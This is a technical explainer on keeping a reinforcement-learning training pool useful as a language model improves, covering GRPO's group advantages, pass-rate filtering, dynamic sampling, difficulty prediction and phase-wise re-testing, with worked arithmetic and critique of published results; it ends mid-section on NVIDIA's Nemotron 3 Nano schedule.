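# Refreshing the training pool as a language model improves

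## Why a fixed training pool loses its value as a model improves

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer program can check. Developers use it after the model has learned to predict text, mainly for mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. The model attempts the problems, the program marks the attempts, and training makes those that passed more likely and those that failed less likely.

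The *policy* is the model in its current state of training. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a problem, and the *verifier* is the program that scores it. In mathematics, the verifier may only compare the final answer with a stored one. When no program can score the attempt, a second language model sometimes does. The *training pool* is the set of problems from which the trainer currently draws its batches. A *static pool* is one that developers chose before training and then left unchanged. A *refresh* is any change in the pool's content during training or between training phases.

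### From rollouts to an update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict a rollout's score, and compares the actual score with that prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it samples several attempts at the same problem from the policy and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

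At each step the trainer draws a batch of problems, the policy writes G rollouts on each, and the verifier returns scores r₁ to r_G. Each rollout then receives an *advantage*, its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, with a limit on the size of each update.

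When eight rollouts are scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single correct answer gives a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If four are correct, the correct rollouts get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The original form of GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy, and in these unanimous groups only that penalty remains. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, omits the penalty, so unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update, although their rollouts take as much compute to generate as any others.

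Groups that contain both correct and incorrect rollouts produce updates that are weighted differently. When k of a group's G rollouts are correct, the update points from the average incorrect rollout toward the average correct one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this update has a coefficient of √(k(G−k))/G, which is 0.5 when four of eight rollouts are correct, 0.33 when seven are, and 0 when all eight are.

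### How often a problem yields a signal

A problem's *pass rate*, p, is the share of the policy's rollouts on it that the verifier accepts. When scores are 0 or 1, their variance is p(1−p): 0.25 at a pass rate of one half, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at either end. A *mixed group* is a set of rollouts on one problem that contains at least one success and one failure. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G, so

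P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) calls this quantity the problem's learnability. With groups of eight, it is 0.992 at a pass rate of 0.5, about 0.57 at 0.1 or 0.9, 0.337 at 0.05 or 0.95, and 0.08 at 0.99. The policy's *frontier* is the set of problems it solves sometimes but not always. A problem is *saturated* when the policy handles it so reliably that its rollouts no longer differ in quality.

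Consider a pool of 1,000 problems, with eight rollouts on each. Training then lifts every problem's pass rate.

| Problems | Pass rate before | Expected mixed groups | Pass rate after | Expected mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1 | 171 | 0.5 | 298 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 397 | 0.9 | 228 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 171 | 0.99 | 23 |
| All 1,000 | 0.50 (mean) | 739 (74%) | 0.81 (mean) | 549 (55%) |

The pool has become less useful for training because the policy has become much better. The 300 hardest problems now produce 127 more mixed groups than before, but the other 700 produce 317 fewer. One pass over the pool still takes 8,000 rollouts, but the number in unanimous groups has risen from about 2,100 to about 3,600. If another round of training raised the pass rate to 0.9 on the 300 hardest problems and 0.99 on the rest, only 22% of groups would be mixed.

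Larger groups delay the decline. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. At that size, nearly every group in the example is mixed at the start and 84% are still mixed after training, but this requires eight times as many rollouts.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the variance by a different argument. They consider an objective that rewards correct answers and penalizes drift from the starting policy at a rate β. They conclude that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under that objective is at least p(1−p)/(2β²), where p is the starting policy's pass rate. The expression works better as an approximation for large β than as a strict lower bound. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the exact divergence is 0.120, slightly below the 0.125 that the formula gives, and at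 β = 0.1 the divergence peaks near a pass rate of 0.1, not 0.5. The argument therefore does not establish that problems the model solves half the time are always best. However, the divergence is zero at pass rates of 0 and 1 for any β, which is enough to support the case against a static pool.

This decline also occurs in real training runs. *DAPO* reports that the number of problems with perfect accuracy kept rising throughout training, so each batch held fewer useful ones. The waste can be large from the start. When Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 250 problems chosen uniformly at random, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were unanimous.

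However, a pool does not always lose value from the first step. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), an agent learned household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The share of unanimous groups averaged 42% and drifted slowly down, which is consistent with an agent that at first failed most tasks in every rollout and then began to succeed at some. The formula predicts that a pool consisting entirely of problems at p = 0.1 would go from 57% mixed groups to 99% as p rose to 0.5, and would lose value only after that. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* that whether a prompt draws out rollouts of differing quality depends on the prompt and the policy together, and that the mismatch between a static collection and the policy tends to worsen as the policy improves.

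In their setting, a language model grades responses to open-ended instructions on a scale. These scores are rarely identical, so the advantages on an easy prompt are rarely exactly zero. Dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies the differences between scores, which on a saturated prompt may be little more than grading noise.

### The same limit in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. It needs no separate reward model. If a verifier can mark the responses, a trainer can generate pairs automatically by sampling K answers and matching each correct one with each incorrect one. With k correct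 answers, there are k(K−k) possible pairs. For K = 8, that gives 16 pairs when four answers are correct, 7 when seven are, and none when all eight are. The same product appears under the square root in GRPO's coefficient. On average, a problem with pass rate p yields K(K−1)p(1−p) pairs, so eight answers yield 14 pairs at p = 0.5, 5 at 0.9 and about half a pair at 0.99. The 1,000-problem pool would supply roughly 8,600 pairs before training and 6,400 after it.

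### Skipping, re-measuring, replacing, creating

The mildest response to a stale pool is to skip the problems that give no signal, without changing the pool itself. *DAPO* does this after generating rollouts, with a step called dynamic sampling that discards groups of rollouts that are all correct or all incorrect and draws more until the batch is full. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes a rule that skips problems before any rollout if the policy solved them in every rollout for the last several epochs (passes through the data). Skipping saves computation but adds no new problems, so when nearly all of the pool is saturated, few problems are left to train on.

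Re-measuring means estimating pass rates again under the current policy and using them to reselect problems. Running trial rollouts on every candidate problem to get these estimates is called *profiling*. Old measurements go out of date during training. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) sorted problems into high, low and zero usefulness at steps 500 and 1,000 of a run and found that a large fraction had changed class in between. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes a check that takes less compute, running a few pilot rollouts per problem and using the remaining budget only on the problems that pass. Its thresholds are deliberately asymmetric because problems typically move from unsolved, through a pass rate near one half, to solved. A rare success on a hard problem therefore suggests that its useful period lies ahead, while a rare failure on an easy problem suggests that this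 period is over.

A trainer can also replace spent problems with others from a *reservoir*, the larger stock of candidates that supplies the pool. A-RSI replaces the entire pool at once when the pool's signal fades. Replacement works as long as the reservoir holds problems at the right level. Creating new problems, or harder versions of old ones, removes that limit, but a new problem comes without a trusted answer and may have no answer at all.

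These ideas are older than language-model reinforcement learning. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) traces them to Elman's 1993 proposal that a network learns faster from tasks of increasing difficulty, and Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the practice in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). Ordering tasks by the designer's idea of difficulty has a mixed record. In *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling*, Campos (2021) pretrained the language model ELMo on texts ordered by length, word rarity, grammatical complexity and similar measures, but found no compelling benefit, and a random ordering did about as well. Work on game-playing agents instead measured difficulty by the learner's performance. In Prioritized Level Replay, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) scored each game level by how badly the agent had mispredicted its own returns there and replayed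 high-scoring levels more often. They also reserved part of the sampling probability for levels with old scores, because a score reflects the agent's ability when it last played that level. This improved results on unseen levels in 10 of 16 test games. PAIRED, introduced by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built new environments. An adversary designed them and was rewarded with the difference between a second agent's return and the learner's, so it gained nothing by building an environment that neither could solve. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that Prioritized Level Replay, which curates existing levels, adapts faster than PAIRED, which generates them.

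### Cost and self-selection

The formulas show that a static pool loses signal, but not that refreshing it produces a better model with the same resources, which is the first thing to check about any refreshing method. Measuring problem difficulty also takes rollouts. A training step in *DAPO* uses 8,192 of them (512 problems, 16 rollouts each), so profiling 1,000 problems with eight rollouts each uses about as many rollouts as one step, and profiling 100,000 uses as many as nearly a hundred steps. In the experiments of Sha and colleagues, dynamic sampling reached 60.5% on a standard mathematics test, against 54.5% for uniform sampling, averaged over three runs. Both methods made the same number of updates, but dynamic sampling generated 8,256 rollouts and uniform sampling only 3,840, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain uniform sampling would have achieved with the larger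 budget. A *matched-data control*, a comparison run with the same amount of data or training but without the feature under test, can address this, but it matters whether the runs match in updates, problems or rollouts.

Using the model's own score to select its data introduces errors, the most obvious of which is sampling noise. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, warn that a pass rate estimated from 8 or 16 rollouts fluctuates substantially even when the model does not change, so they smooth it over time, although a smoothed estimate also lags behind an improving policy. A policy that fails a problem one time in ten will get eight successes out of eight 43% of the time, and a rule that retires problems after one perfect group would then retire this one while it was still useful. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) checked such estimates against larger samples. It took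 50 problems with exactly one correct answer in eight from each of two mathematics datasets, then generated 128 answers to each problem. The pass rate turned out to be below one in eight for 24 of the 50 problems in one dataset and 15 in the other, so the groups of eight had made these problems look easier than they were.

More rollouts reduce this noise but don't correct a faulty verifier. If a problem is ambiguous and the verifier accepts some sound answers but rejects others, its groups stay mixed however capable the policy becomes. A selector that picks problems with mixed groups will keep this one and drop correctly graded problems as they saturate, so the share of bad problems in the pool can grow. Luo and colleagues note a related fault in multiple-choice data, where a model can reach the correct option through flawed reasoning, making the problem look easy.

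Selection also narrows the range of problems the policy trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding unanimous groups at a fixed group size biases training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems. The arithmetic supports this for hard problems. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all eight rollouts in a group will fail 92% of the time, and the trainer will discard the problem. With 64 rollouts, the group would be mixed almost half the time. Whether such a problem counts as too hard for the policy therefore depends partly on the number of rollouts.

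## Choosing from a fixed pool at every training step

A trainer can keep training at the edge of the policy's ability without changing the pool, by choosing which problems enter each batch. It can generate rollouts first and discard the groups that give no signal, or it can predict each problem's pass rate and generate rollouts only for problems likely to give a signal. Prediction wastes fewer rollouts, but the predictions can be wrong or out of date, whereas discarding relies on fresh measurements.

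### Filtering after the rollouts

In the online difficulty filtering of Bae and colleagues, each training step begins with an empty batch and a queue of every problem in the pool, least-visited problems first. The trainer takes problems from the front of the queue, up to a set number at once, and the policy writes G rollouts on each. When a problem's rollouts are complete, the next problem in the queue starts without waiting for the others. The trainer raises the completed problem's visit count by one and compares its share of correct rollouts with a lower and an upper threshold. If the share lies between them, the problem and its rollouts enter the batch. If not, the trainer discards the rollouts. When the batch holds N problems, the trainer cancels any unfinished rollouts and updates the policy with GRPO.

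Refilling keeps the batch size constant. A filter that only removed problems would leave a different number at each step, and Bae and colleagues cite earlier work that linked such fluctuations to unstable training. Cancelling unfinished jobs may make problems that need long rollouts more likely to miss the batch, since they finish late. The visit count partly compensates for this, because a cancelled problem's count does not rise and the problem returns to the front of the queue at the next step.

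The algorithm bases every decision on rollouts from the current policy and stores no pass rates. If it accepts a problem, the rollouts for that problem also serve as training data.

Bae and colleagues tried two kinds of thresholds. Balanced thresholds lie at equal distances from one half, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Skewed thresholds cut off only one end, for example by accepting every pass rate below 0.6, including zero. With 16 rollouts per problem, as in their runs, the range 0.2–0.8 admits problems with 4 to 12 correct rollouts, 0.3–0.7 admits 5 to 11, and 0.4–0.6 admits 7 to 9. The narrowest range rejects many problems that belong in it. If a problem's true pass rate is exactly one half, its measured pass rate falls within 0.4–0.6 only 55% of the time, compared with 92% for 0.3–0.7.

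The argument for balanced thresholds is that the variance p(1−p) is the same at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, so variance gives no reason to cut off only one end. Bae and colleagues extend this argument from correct-or-incorrect marks to graded scores. If a problem's scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the divergence between the starting policy and the best policy is exactly σ²/(2β²), where β is again the rate of the penalty for drift. They also argue that a batch with similar numbers of successes and failures lets training balance reinforcing good rollouts with penalizing bad ones.

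Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, compared target pass rates from 0.1 to 0.9, using a method that picks problems near the target throughout a run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model at each target and evaluated it on MinervaMath, a set of undergraduate-level problems. A target of 0.5 gave the best result. With a target of 0.9, the model improved fastest at first but soon leveled off, and a target of 0.1 gave the worst result. The variance is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, so it can't fully explain these results.

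The dynamic sampling in *DAPO* drops only unanimous groups, which is the widest possible balanced range. Adding it to a 32-billion-parameter model's training raised the score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the five changes *DAPO* made to plain GRPO. Dynamic sampling was added last, however, so the eight-point gain may not hold without the other four changes.

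### How much filtering helped

Bae and colleagues ran their main comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after brief supervised training on 1,107 worked solutions. Each of the 256 reinforcement learning steps used 16 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. For the offline alternatives, they measured pass rates once, before training, using either the model's own starting checkpoint or a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, then the average without AIME.

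| Training | Average (%) | Without AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 20.2 | 25.2 |
| GRPO, no filter | 26.3 | 32.1 |
| Offline filter, starting checkpoint | 26.3 | 30.4 |
| Offline filter, larger model | 28.4 | 33.9 |
| Online, skewed (best of six) | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Online, unanimous groups dropped | 27.3 | 34.4 |
| Online, 0.1–0.9 | 28.4 | 32.2 |
| Online, 0.2–0.8 | 29.8 | 34.8 |
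| Online, 0.3–0.7 | 30.1 | 35.9 |
| Online, 0.4–0.6 | 29.9 | 35.7 |

Every balanced range beat unfiltered GRPO and every skewed range fell below it. The paper also reads the averages as a nearly steady improvement from looser to tighter thresholds, but that pattern depends on AIME, where the rise from 3.3% to 13.3% amounts to three more problems solved. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, show how unsteady such scores are. They tested a Qwen2.5-3B model on the same competition every ten steps of ordinary GRPO training, with eight attempts per problem, and its accuracy moved between 5.4% and 9.2% without a trend. Without AIME, the range 0.3–0.7 still beats unfiltered training by almost four points. However, 0.1–0.9 barely improves on no filter, and dropping only unanimous groups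 does nearly as well as 0.2–0.8. (The paper prints 27.3 as the average for that filter, although its five scores average 28.1.)

One of the skewed results is hard to explain by signal alone. Dropping only the all-correct groups and refilling the batch should raise the share of mixed groups, yet that run averaged 24.2, about two points below unfiltered training. The balance between successes and failures may matter a good deal, or single runs may differ by a couple of points. The paper reports one score per setting, so either explanation is possible. The scoring also awarded up to one point each for format and for avoiding mixed languages. Responses in a group with uniform accuracy could therefore still differ slightly in total score, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify those differences. In these runs, filtering may have removed noise as well as groups with no signal.

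The offline results are the most direct evidence on whether selection has to follow the policy. At the same thresholds, filtering once with the larger model gained 2.1 points over unfiltered training, and filtering at every step gained another 1.4, or 0.9 without AIME. More than half of the benefit therefore came from choosing suitable problems once. The run was also short, at 4,096 problem groups, so a static selection may not have had time to go badly out of date.

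On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 39.6% without a filter to 39.9% when the trainer dropped only unanimous groups, and to 41.8% with the range 0.3–0.7. The paper's headline gain of 12 points on the AMC competition is measured against the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, and the gain over unfiltered GRPO was 4.8 points. All the experiments were in mathematics.

To check that the selection changed with the policy, Bae and colleagues also measured how often different checkpoints failed the problems in batches that the 0.2–0.8 filter had accepted. The policy in training failed about half the time throughout. The starting checkpoint and the finished model both failed more often on later batches than on earlier ones, so the accepted problems had become steadily harder. The gains on MATH500, a standard 500-problem test, were largest at the third and fourth of its five difficulty levels.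 At the easiest level, accuracy with the range 0.3–0.7 fell from 88.4% to 83.7%, a drop of only about two problems.

### The cost of discarded rollouts

Suppose a trainer needs a batch of 128 problems and 55% of the pool's groups are mixed, as in the 1,000-problem example after one round of training. To fill the batch with mixed groups, the trainer must try 233.3 problems on average. At eight rollouts each, that takes 1,866 rollouts, compared with 1,024 for 128 problems. Tighter thresholds quickly increase the number of rollouts needed.

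| Correct rollouts accepted, out of 8 | Share of problems accepted | Rollouts to fill a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 1,024 |
| 1 to 7 (unanimous groups dropped) | 55% | 1,866 |
| 2 to 6 (0.2–0.8) | 35% | 2,889 |
| 3 to 5 (0.3–0.7) | 23% | 4,481 |
| 4 only (0.4–0.6) | 8% | about 12,200 |

An unfiltered batch of 1,024 rollouts contains about 70 mixed groups, and the filtered batch contains 128. Both require 14.6 rollouts per mixed group, so dynamic sampling doesn't reduce the generation needed for each one. It puts more mixed groups into each update and avoids computing updates on empty groups. A matched-data control here would be ordinary training on a batch nearly twice as large.

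Refilling the batch takes some extra computation. In the published algorithm for *DAPO*, the trainer draws another whole batch whenever it is short of mixed groups. In the example, the first 128 problems supply about 70 mixed groups and the next 128 bring the total to about 141, so the step usually takes 2,048 rollouts and leaves some mixed groups over. The method of Bae and colleagues adds one problem at a time, but it loses the unfinished jobs it cancels.

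The measured overhead is similar. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, dynamic sampling generated 2.0 times as many rollouts as GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 times as many for a 7-billion-parameter one. LILO, a method that oversamples and keeps the groups closest to a pass rate of one half, generated four times as many. Kong, Guo and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that a training step took 2.33 times as long with dynamic sampling as with their own method, which runs at about the speed of random sampling.

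*DAPO* reports, by contrast, that dynamic sampling hardly affects total training time. When all rollouts must finish before the update begins, the longest ones determine how long generation takes, and extra problems can run on hardware that would otherwise be idle. Training also needed fewer steps. Both accounts may be right for their own settings. The *DAPO* run allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while Kong and colleagues capped them at 4,096 and Kim and colleagues at 3,072, which probably left less idle time to fill. Checking answers can also be slow. In programming tasks, the verifier has to execute each program, and Kim and colleagues found oversampling particularly ineffective on these tasks.

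In Bae and colleagues' runs, training with the range 0.4–0.6 passed the best validation score of unfiltered GRPO in less than half as many steps, but filling the batches took so many rollouts that the full run lasted longer. Filtering still reached that score in less wall-clock time.

### Predicting difficulty from a few reference questions

Sun and colleagues avoid much of this waste by measuring only a sample of the pool. Every two training steps, the trainer draws 256 reference questions at random, and the policy generates eight rollouts for each. The share of rollouts that fail is the question's difficulty, d. A predictor then estimates the difficulty of every other question from its similarity to the reference questions.

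The predictor converts each question's text into an embedding, a list of h numbers that places similar questions near each other. For a new question with embedding z_q, reference question i receives the weight

a_i = exp(z_q·z_i/√h) / Σ_j exp(z_q·z_j/√h)

and the predicted difficulty is the weighted average Σ a_i d_i. A small network then adjusts the prediction using the mean and standard deviation of the reference difficulties. In one example, the new question concerned a circle inside a rhombus. The predictor gave almost half of the total weight to another question about a circle inside a rhombus, which the policy had failed in every rollout. The predicted difficulty was 0.907, and the policy did fail the new question every time.

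The trainer samples questions with a probability proportional to exp(−|d̂ − 0.5|/0.001), where d̂ is the predicted difficulty. A question whose prediction is 0.01 further from one half is about 22,000 times less likely to enter the batch, so in practice the trainer picks the questions with predictions closest to one half. As training makes a question easier, its prediction should move away from one half, and the trainer should pick others instead.

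Sun and colleagues justify the target of one half by proving that the expected squared length of the gradient is proportional to p(1−p)(1−1/G), provided that a group's scores and gradients are only weakly related. They checked this condition on two model-dataset combinations and found that the terms the proof omits were about 8% as large as the rest. However, a gradient's length includes sampling noise as well as useful signal, and the omitted terms are the ones that link a rollout's score to its gradient. The proof is therefore weaker evidence for the target than the training results are.

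#### How accurate the predictions are

The correlation between predicted and measured difficulty averaged 0.70 to 0.78 across six combinations of model and dataset. The predictions therefore account for roughly half to three fifths of the variation in measured difficulty, and some of the rest is noise from measuring with only eight rollouts. The selected batches contained 25.4% more questions with mixed groups than uniformly selected batches did.

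This accuracy depends on training the predictor. Embeddings from an existing mathematics model gave correlations of only 0.07 to 0.27. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a small network on top of that model, using the successes and failures of other language models, none of which later served as the policy. They trained a new predictor for a test on science questions. Once trained, the predictor processes 10,000 questions in 1.71 seconds.

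#### What rollout replay adds

The second part of the method, rollout replay, reduces the number of new rollouts. In each batch of 512 questions, half get new rollouts and half reuse stored rollouts from recent steps. The store holds 256 or 512 questions, keeps only mixed groups and drops the oldest first. An earlier version of the policy generated the stored rollouts, so the trainer also keeps the probability that version assigned to each token. The update measures changes in probability from those values and limits the size of the changes, which corrects for much of the difference between the earlier and current versions.

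Ordinary GRPO in this setup generates 4,096 rollouts per step. Sun and colleagues generate 2,048 per step for training and another 2,048 every second step for the reference questions. This averages 3,072 per step, a quarter fewer than ordinary GRPO. Since generation accounted for 46% to 54% of the time per step, this should cut step time by about 12% to 14%, close to the measured 11% to 13%. Without replay, the reference questions would raise the average to 5,120 rollouts per step, a quarter more than ordinary GRPO but still well below the number dynamic sampling requires. Reusing reference rollouts with predicted difficulties near one half can recover part of this overhead.

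The method matched the final accuracy of 60 GRPO steps with 13% to 57% fewer steps and cut total training time by 23% to 62% (40.7% on average). Most of the time saved came from needing fewer steps. These results average three runs per setting and leave out the small competition benchmarks. Halving the reference set to 128 questions made little difference. Selection also worked better than a fixed easy-to-hard curriculum based on difficulty ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

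These savings are relative to GRPO with uniformly chosen questions, so they don't show how the method compares with dynamic sampling. The reported total combines only the saving in steps and the saving per step, so it leaves out the compute used to train the predictor. That omission matters more for a developer who trains a single model in a new domain than for one who can reuse the predictor in many runs.

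### Noisy and stale pass rates

Predictions take less compute when they come from records that training already produces. Each time a problem enters a batch, the training run measures its current pass rate and can store the result. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used such records to train its model Kimi k1.5, sampling each problem with probability proportional to one minus its latest pass rate.

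Kong and colleagues object that a problem's pass rate at a single step is unstable. When they followed individual problems through ordinary GRPO training, the pass rates swung widely even as they generally rose. Part of this variation is sampling noise, because each pass rate is measured on a small group of attempts. Sampling in proportion to failure also has the drawback of favoring problems the policy never solves.

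Their remedy, competence-difficulty alignment sampling, combines all of a problem's past results into one difficulty score, D. The policy's competence, C, is the negative of the average D over the pool. Before each visit to a problem, the method calculates an expected pass rate, σ(C − D), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. After the rollouts, it subtracts the actual pass rate from the expected one and sets D to the average of these differences over all visits to that problem.

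Both scores start at zero, so the first expected pass rate is 0.5. If the policy then solves a problem in seven of eight rollouts, the difference is 0.5 − 0.875, and D becomes −0.375. If competence has risen to 0.1 by the second visit, the expected pass rate is σ(0.475), or about 0.62. If the policy solves only four of eight this time, the difference is +0.12 and D moves to about −0.13. The second group alone would suggest a pass rate of one half, but under D the problem still counts as somewhat easier than that rate implies.

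At each step, the trainer takes the problems with D closest to C, half from just above it and half from just below. During the first pass through the data, it picks problems at random so that each one gets a score. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH dataset of competition problems for 110 steps and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Random sampling reached 44.09%, sampling in proportion to failure 44.66%, dynamic sampling 45.52% and their own method, alignment sampling, 45.89%. On programming problems, dynamic sampling scored slightly higher than alignment sampling, at 18.32% against 18.24%. These differences are too small to establish that alignment sampling trains a better model than dynamic sampling, but it reached about the same accuracy in less than half the time per step.

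In one comparison, a problem's history was more informative than its latest result. Two problems had perfect groups at their last visit, but one had taken 25 visits to get there and the other only 6. Over 32 further attempts, the policy solved the first problem 69% of the time and the second every time.

Like other smoothed estimates, however, the score lags behind the policy. After 25 visits, a new result has a weight of only 1/25, the same as a result from the start of training. The reward curve is consistent with this lag. When selection began after the first pass, the average pass rate jumped above 0.8, then fell and settled near 0.55. Kong and colleagues describe the jump as the method finding problems that had become easy. The jump would also be expected if the scores from the first pass were outdated and made those problems look harder than they were by then.

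Kim and colleagues' main objection to stored histories is that they go stale. Their mathematics pool had about 40,000 questions and each batch had 128, so one pass would take more than 300 steps. A question's record could be hundreds of steps old when the question next came up, and the policy may have improved substantially since then. Sun and colleagues' reference questions avoid this staleness because the policy attempts a new sample of them every two steps.

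Kim and colleagues take their estimates from a network that their training method already needs. The method, PACED-RL, builds on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a policy to produce answers in proportion to a target distribution and so preserve more variety than GRPO. The target for an answer y to a problem x is its probability under the policy that wrote the rollouts, π_old, multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. These values have to sum to one, so the method trains a small network to estimate the normalizing constant, or partition function, Z(x). The network and the updated policy, π_θ, share the loss

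[log Z(x) + log π_θ(y|x) − log π_old(y|x) − r/β]²

For a squared loss, the best value of log Z(x) is the average of the terms it offsets. When the two policies are nearly identical, the log-probabilities cancel and this average is p/β, where p is the pass rate under π_old, so the pass rate is approximately β log Z(x). The exact expression also subtracts β times the divergence between the two policies, but that term stayed below 0.004 in the measured run. The network in effect learns to predict each problem's mean score. Because all problems share the network, training on some of them also updates the estimates for the others. Estimating pass rates for the whole pool took 0.035 to 0.11 seconds in training steps that lasted more than five minutes.

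PACED-RL trains on the problems with estimated pass rates closest to one half. It also replays correct answers to the problems whose estimates had been least accurate. The next table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. MoPPS stores each problem's history and uses it to update a statistical estimate of the pass rate.

| Method | Rollouts relative to GRPO | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
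|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 29.1 | 37.2 |
| MoPPS | 1.0 | 30.4 | 38.6 |
| Dynamic sampling | 2.0 (1.5B), 2.5 (7B) | 31.2 | 39.4 |
| LILO | 4.0 | 31.2 | 40.1 |
| PACED-RL | 1.0 | 32.1 | 40.1 |

PACED-RL matches or beats the methods that oversample while generating no more rollouts than GRPO. Without replay, however, its average for the smaller model falls to 30.2%, slightly below MoPPS. PACED-RL also uses a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresher estimates, but it provides no evidence that they alone produced a better model than stored histories did. Stale estimates are a reasonable concern in a large pool, but these results don't show how much they harm training.

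*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that chooses among categories, such as difficulty levels or problem types, so it doesn't need estimates for individual problems. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. A category's payoff is the average absolute value of the advantages its problems produce. With scores of 0 and 1 and GRPO's usual normalization, that average is 2√(p(1−p)) for a problem with an observed pass rate p, so the bandit also favors intermediate difficulty. After each step, the method moves its estimate for a category toward the latest payoff, which lets its preference shift as the policy improves. Chen and colleagues report better results on harder problems outside the training distribution in planning, inductive reasoning and mathematics, as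 well as more even skills when they trained on several domains at once. A category's estimate draws on many problems, so it should be less noisy than a single problem's, but it doesn't show which problems within the category are still useful.

### When the pool runs out

All of these methods keep choosing from the same problems, and the choice gets harder as the policy improves. In Kong and colleagues' runs, the share of problems in each batch that gave no training signal fell sharply once alignment sampling began, then rose slightly late in training. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing number of such problems in the whole pool. PACED-RL ended up training on the hardest part of its dataset.

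If the share of mixed groups in the 1,000-problem pool fell to 22%, dynamic sampling would need more than 4,500 rollouts to fill a batch of 128. If no problem fell between the thresholds, Bae and colleagues' loop would keep generating rollouts without completing a batch. A more accurate predictor would find the remaining useful problems with fewer rollouts, but it wouldn't add useful problems to the pool.

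## Re-testing every task between training phases: Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen-CUA

A developer can also keep the pool fixed during a training phase, then test every candidate task with the current model and choose a new pool for the next phase. This takes a large number of rollouts at once, but every task gets a fresh measurement under the same model, and tasks that an earlier test excluded can return. NVIDIA and Alibaba's Qwen team both describe training large models this way.

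### A schedule from easy to hard

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is NVIDIA's report on an open language model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active at a time. NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following, tool use and other tasks, all in the same run. The task sets contain about 350,000 items in total and range in size from 135,000 multiple-choice questions to 690 simulated office tasks.

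Before the run, NVIDIA tests the supervised checkpoint on every task and drops the tasks that the checkpoint solves in every trial. Tasks that it never solves stay in the pool. Each batch takes a fixed share of its tasks from each domain, so that large domains don't displace small ones. Within a domain, the trainer picks tasks so that their pass rates follow a Gaussian distribution around a target mean. That mean falls linearly over the run, so the batches shift from mostly easy tasks to mostly hard ones.

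NVIDIA used this kind of schedule earlier, in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), with a stricter filter that removed every question answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts. The pass rates came from a 49-billion-parameter model, although the model in training was about five times larger and from the same family. When too few questions remained near the target pass rate, the trainer filled the rest of the batch with questions from the pass rates that had the most left.

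For example, suppose each task's pass rate comes from eight trials and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.15. When the mean is 0.75, of every 100 places, 37 go to tasks solved six times, 26 each to tasks solved five or seven times, and 9 to tasks solved four times. When the mean drops to 0.25, 34 go to tasks solved twice and 8 to tasks the checkpoint never solved.

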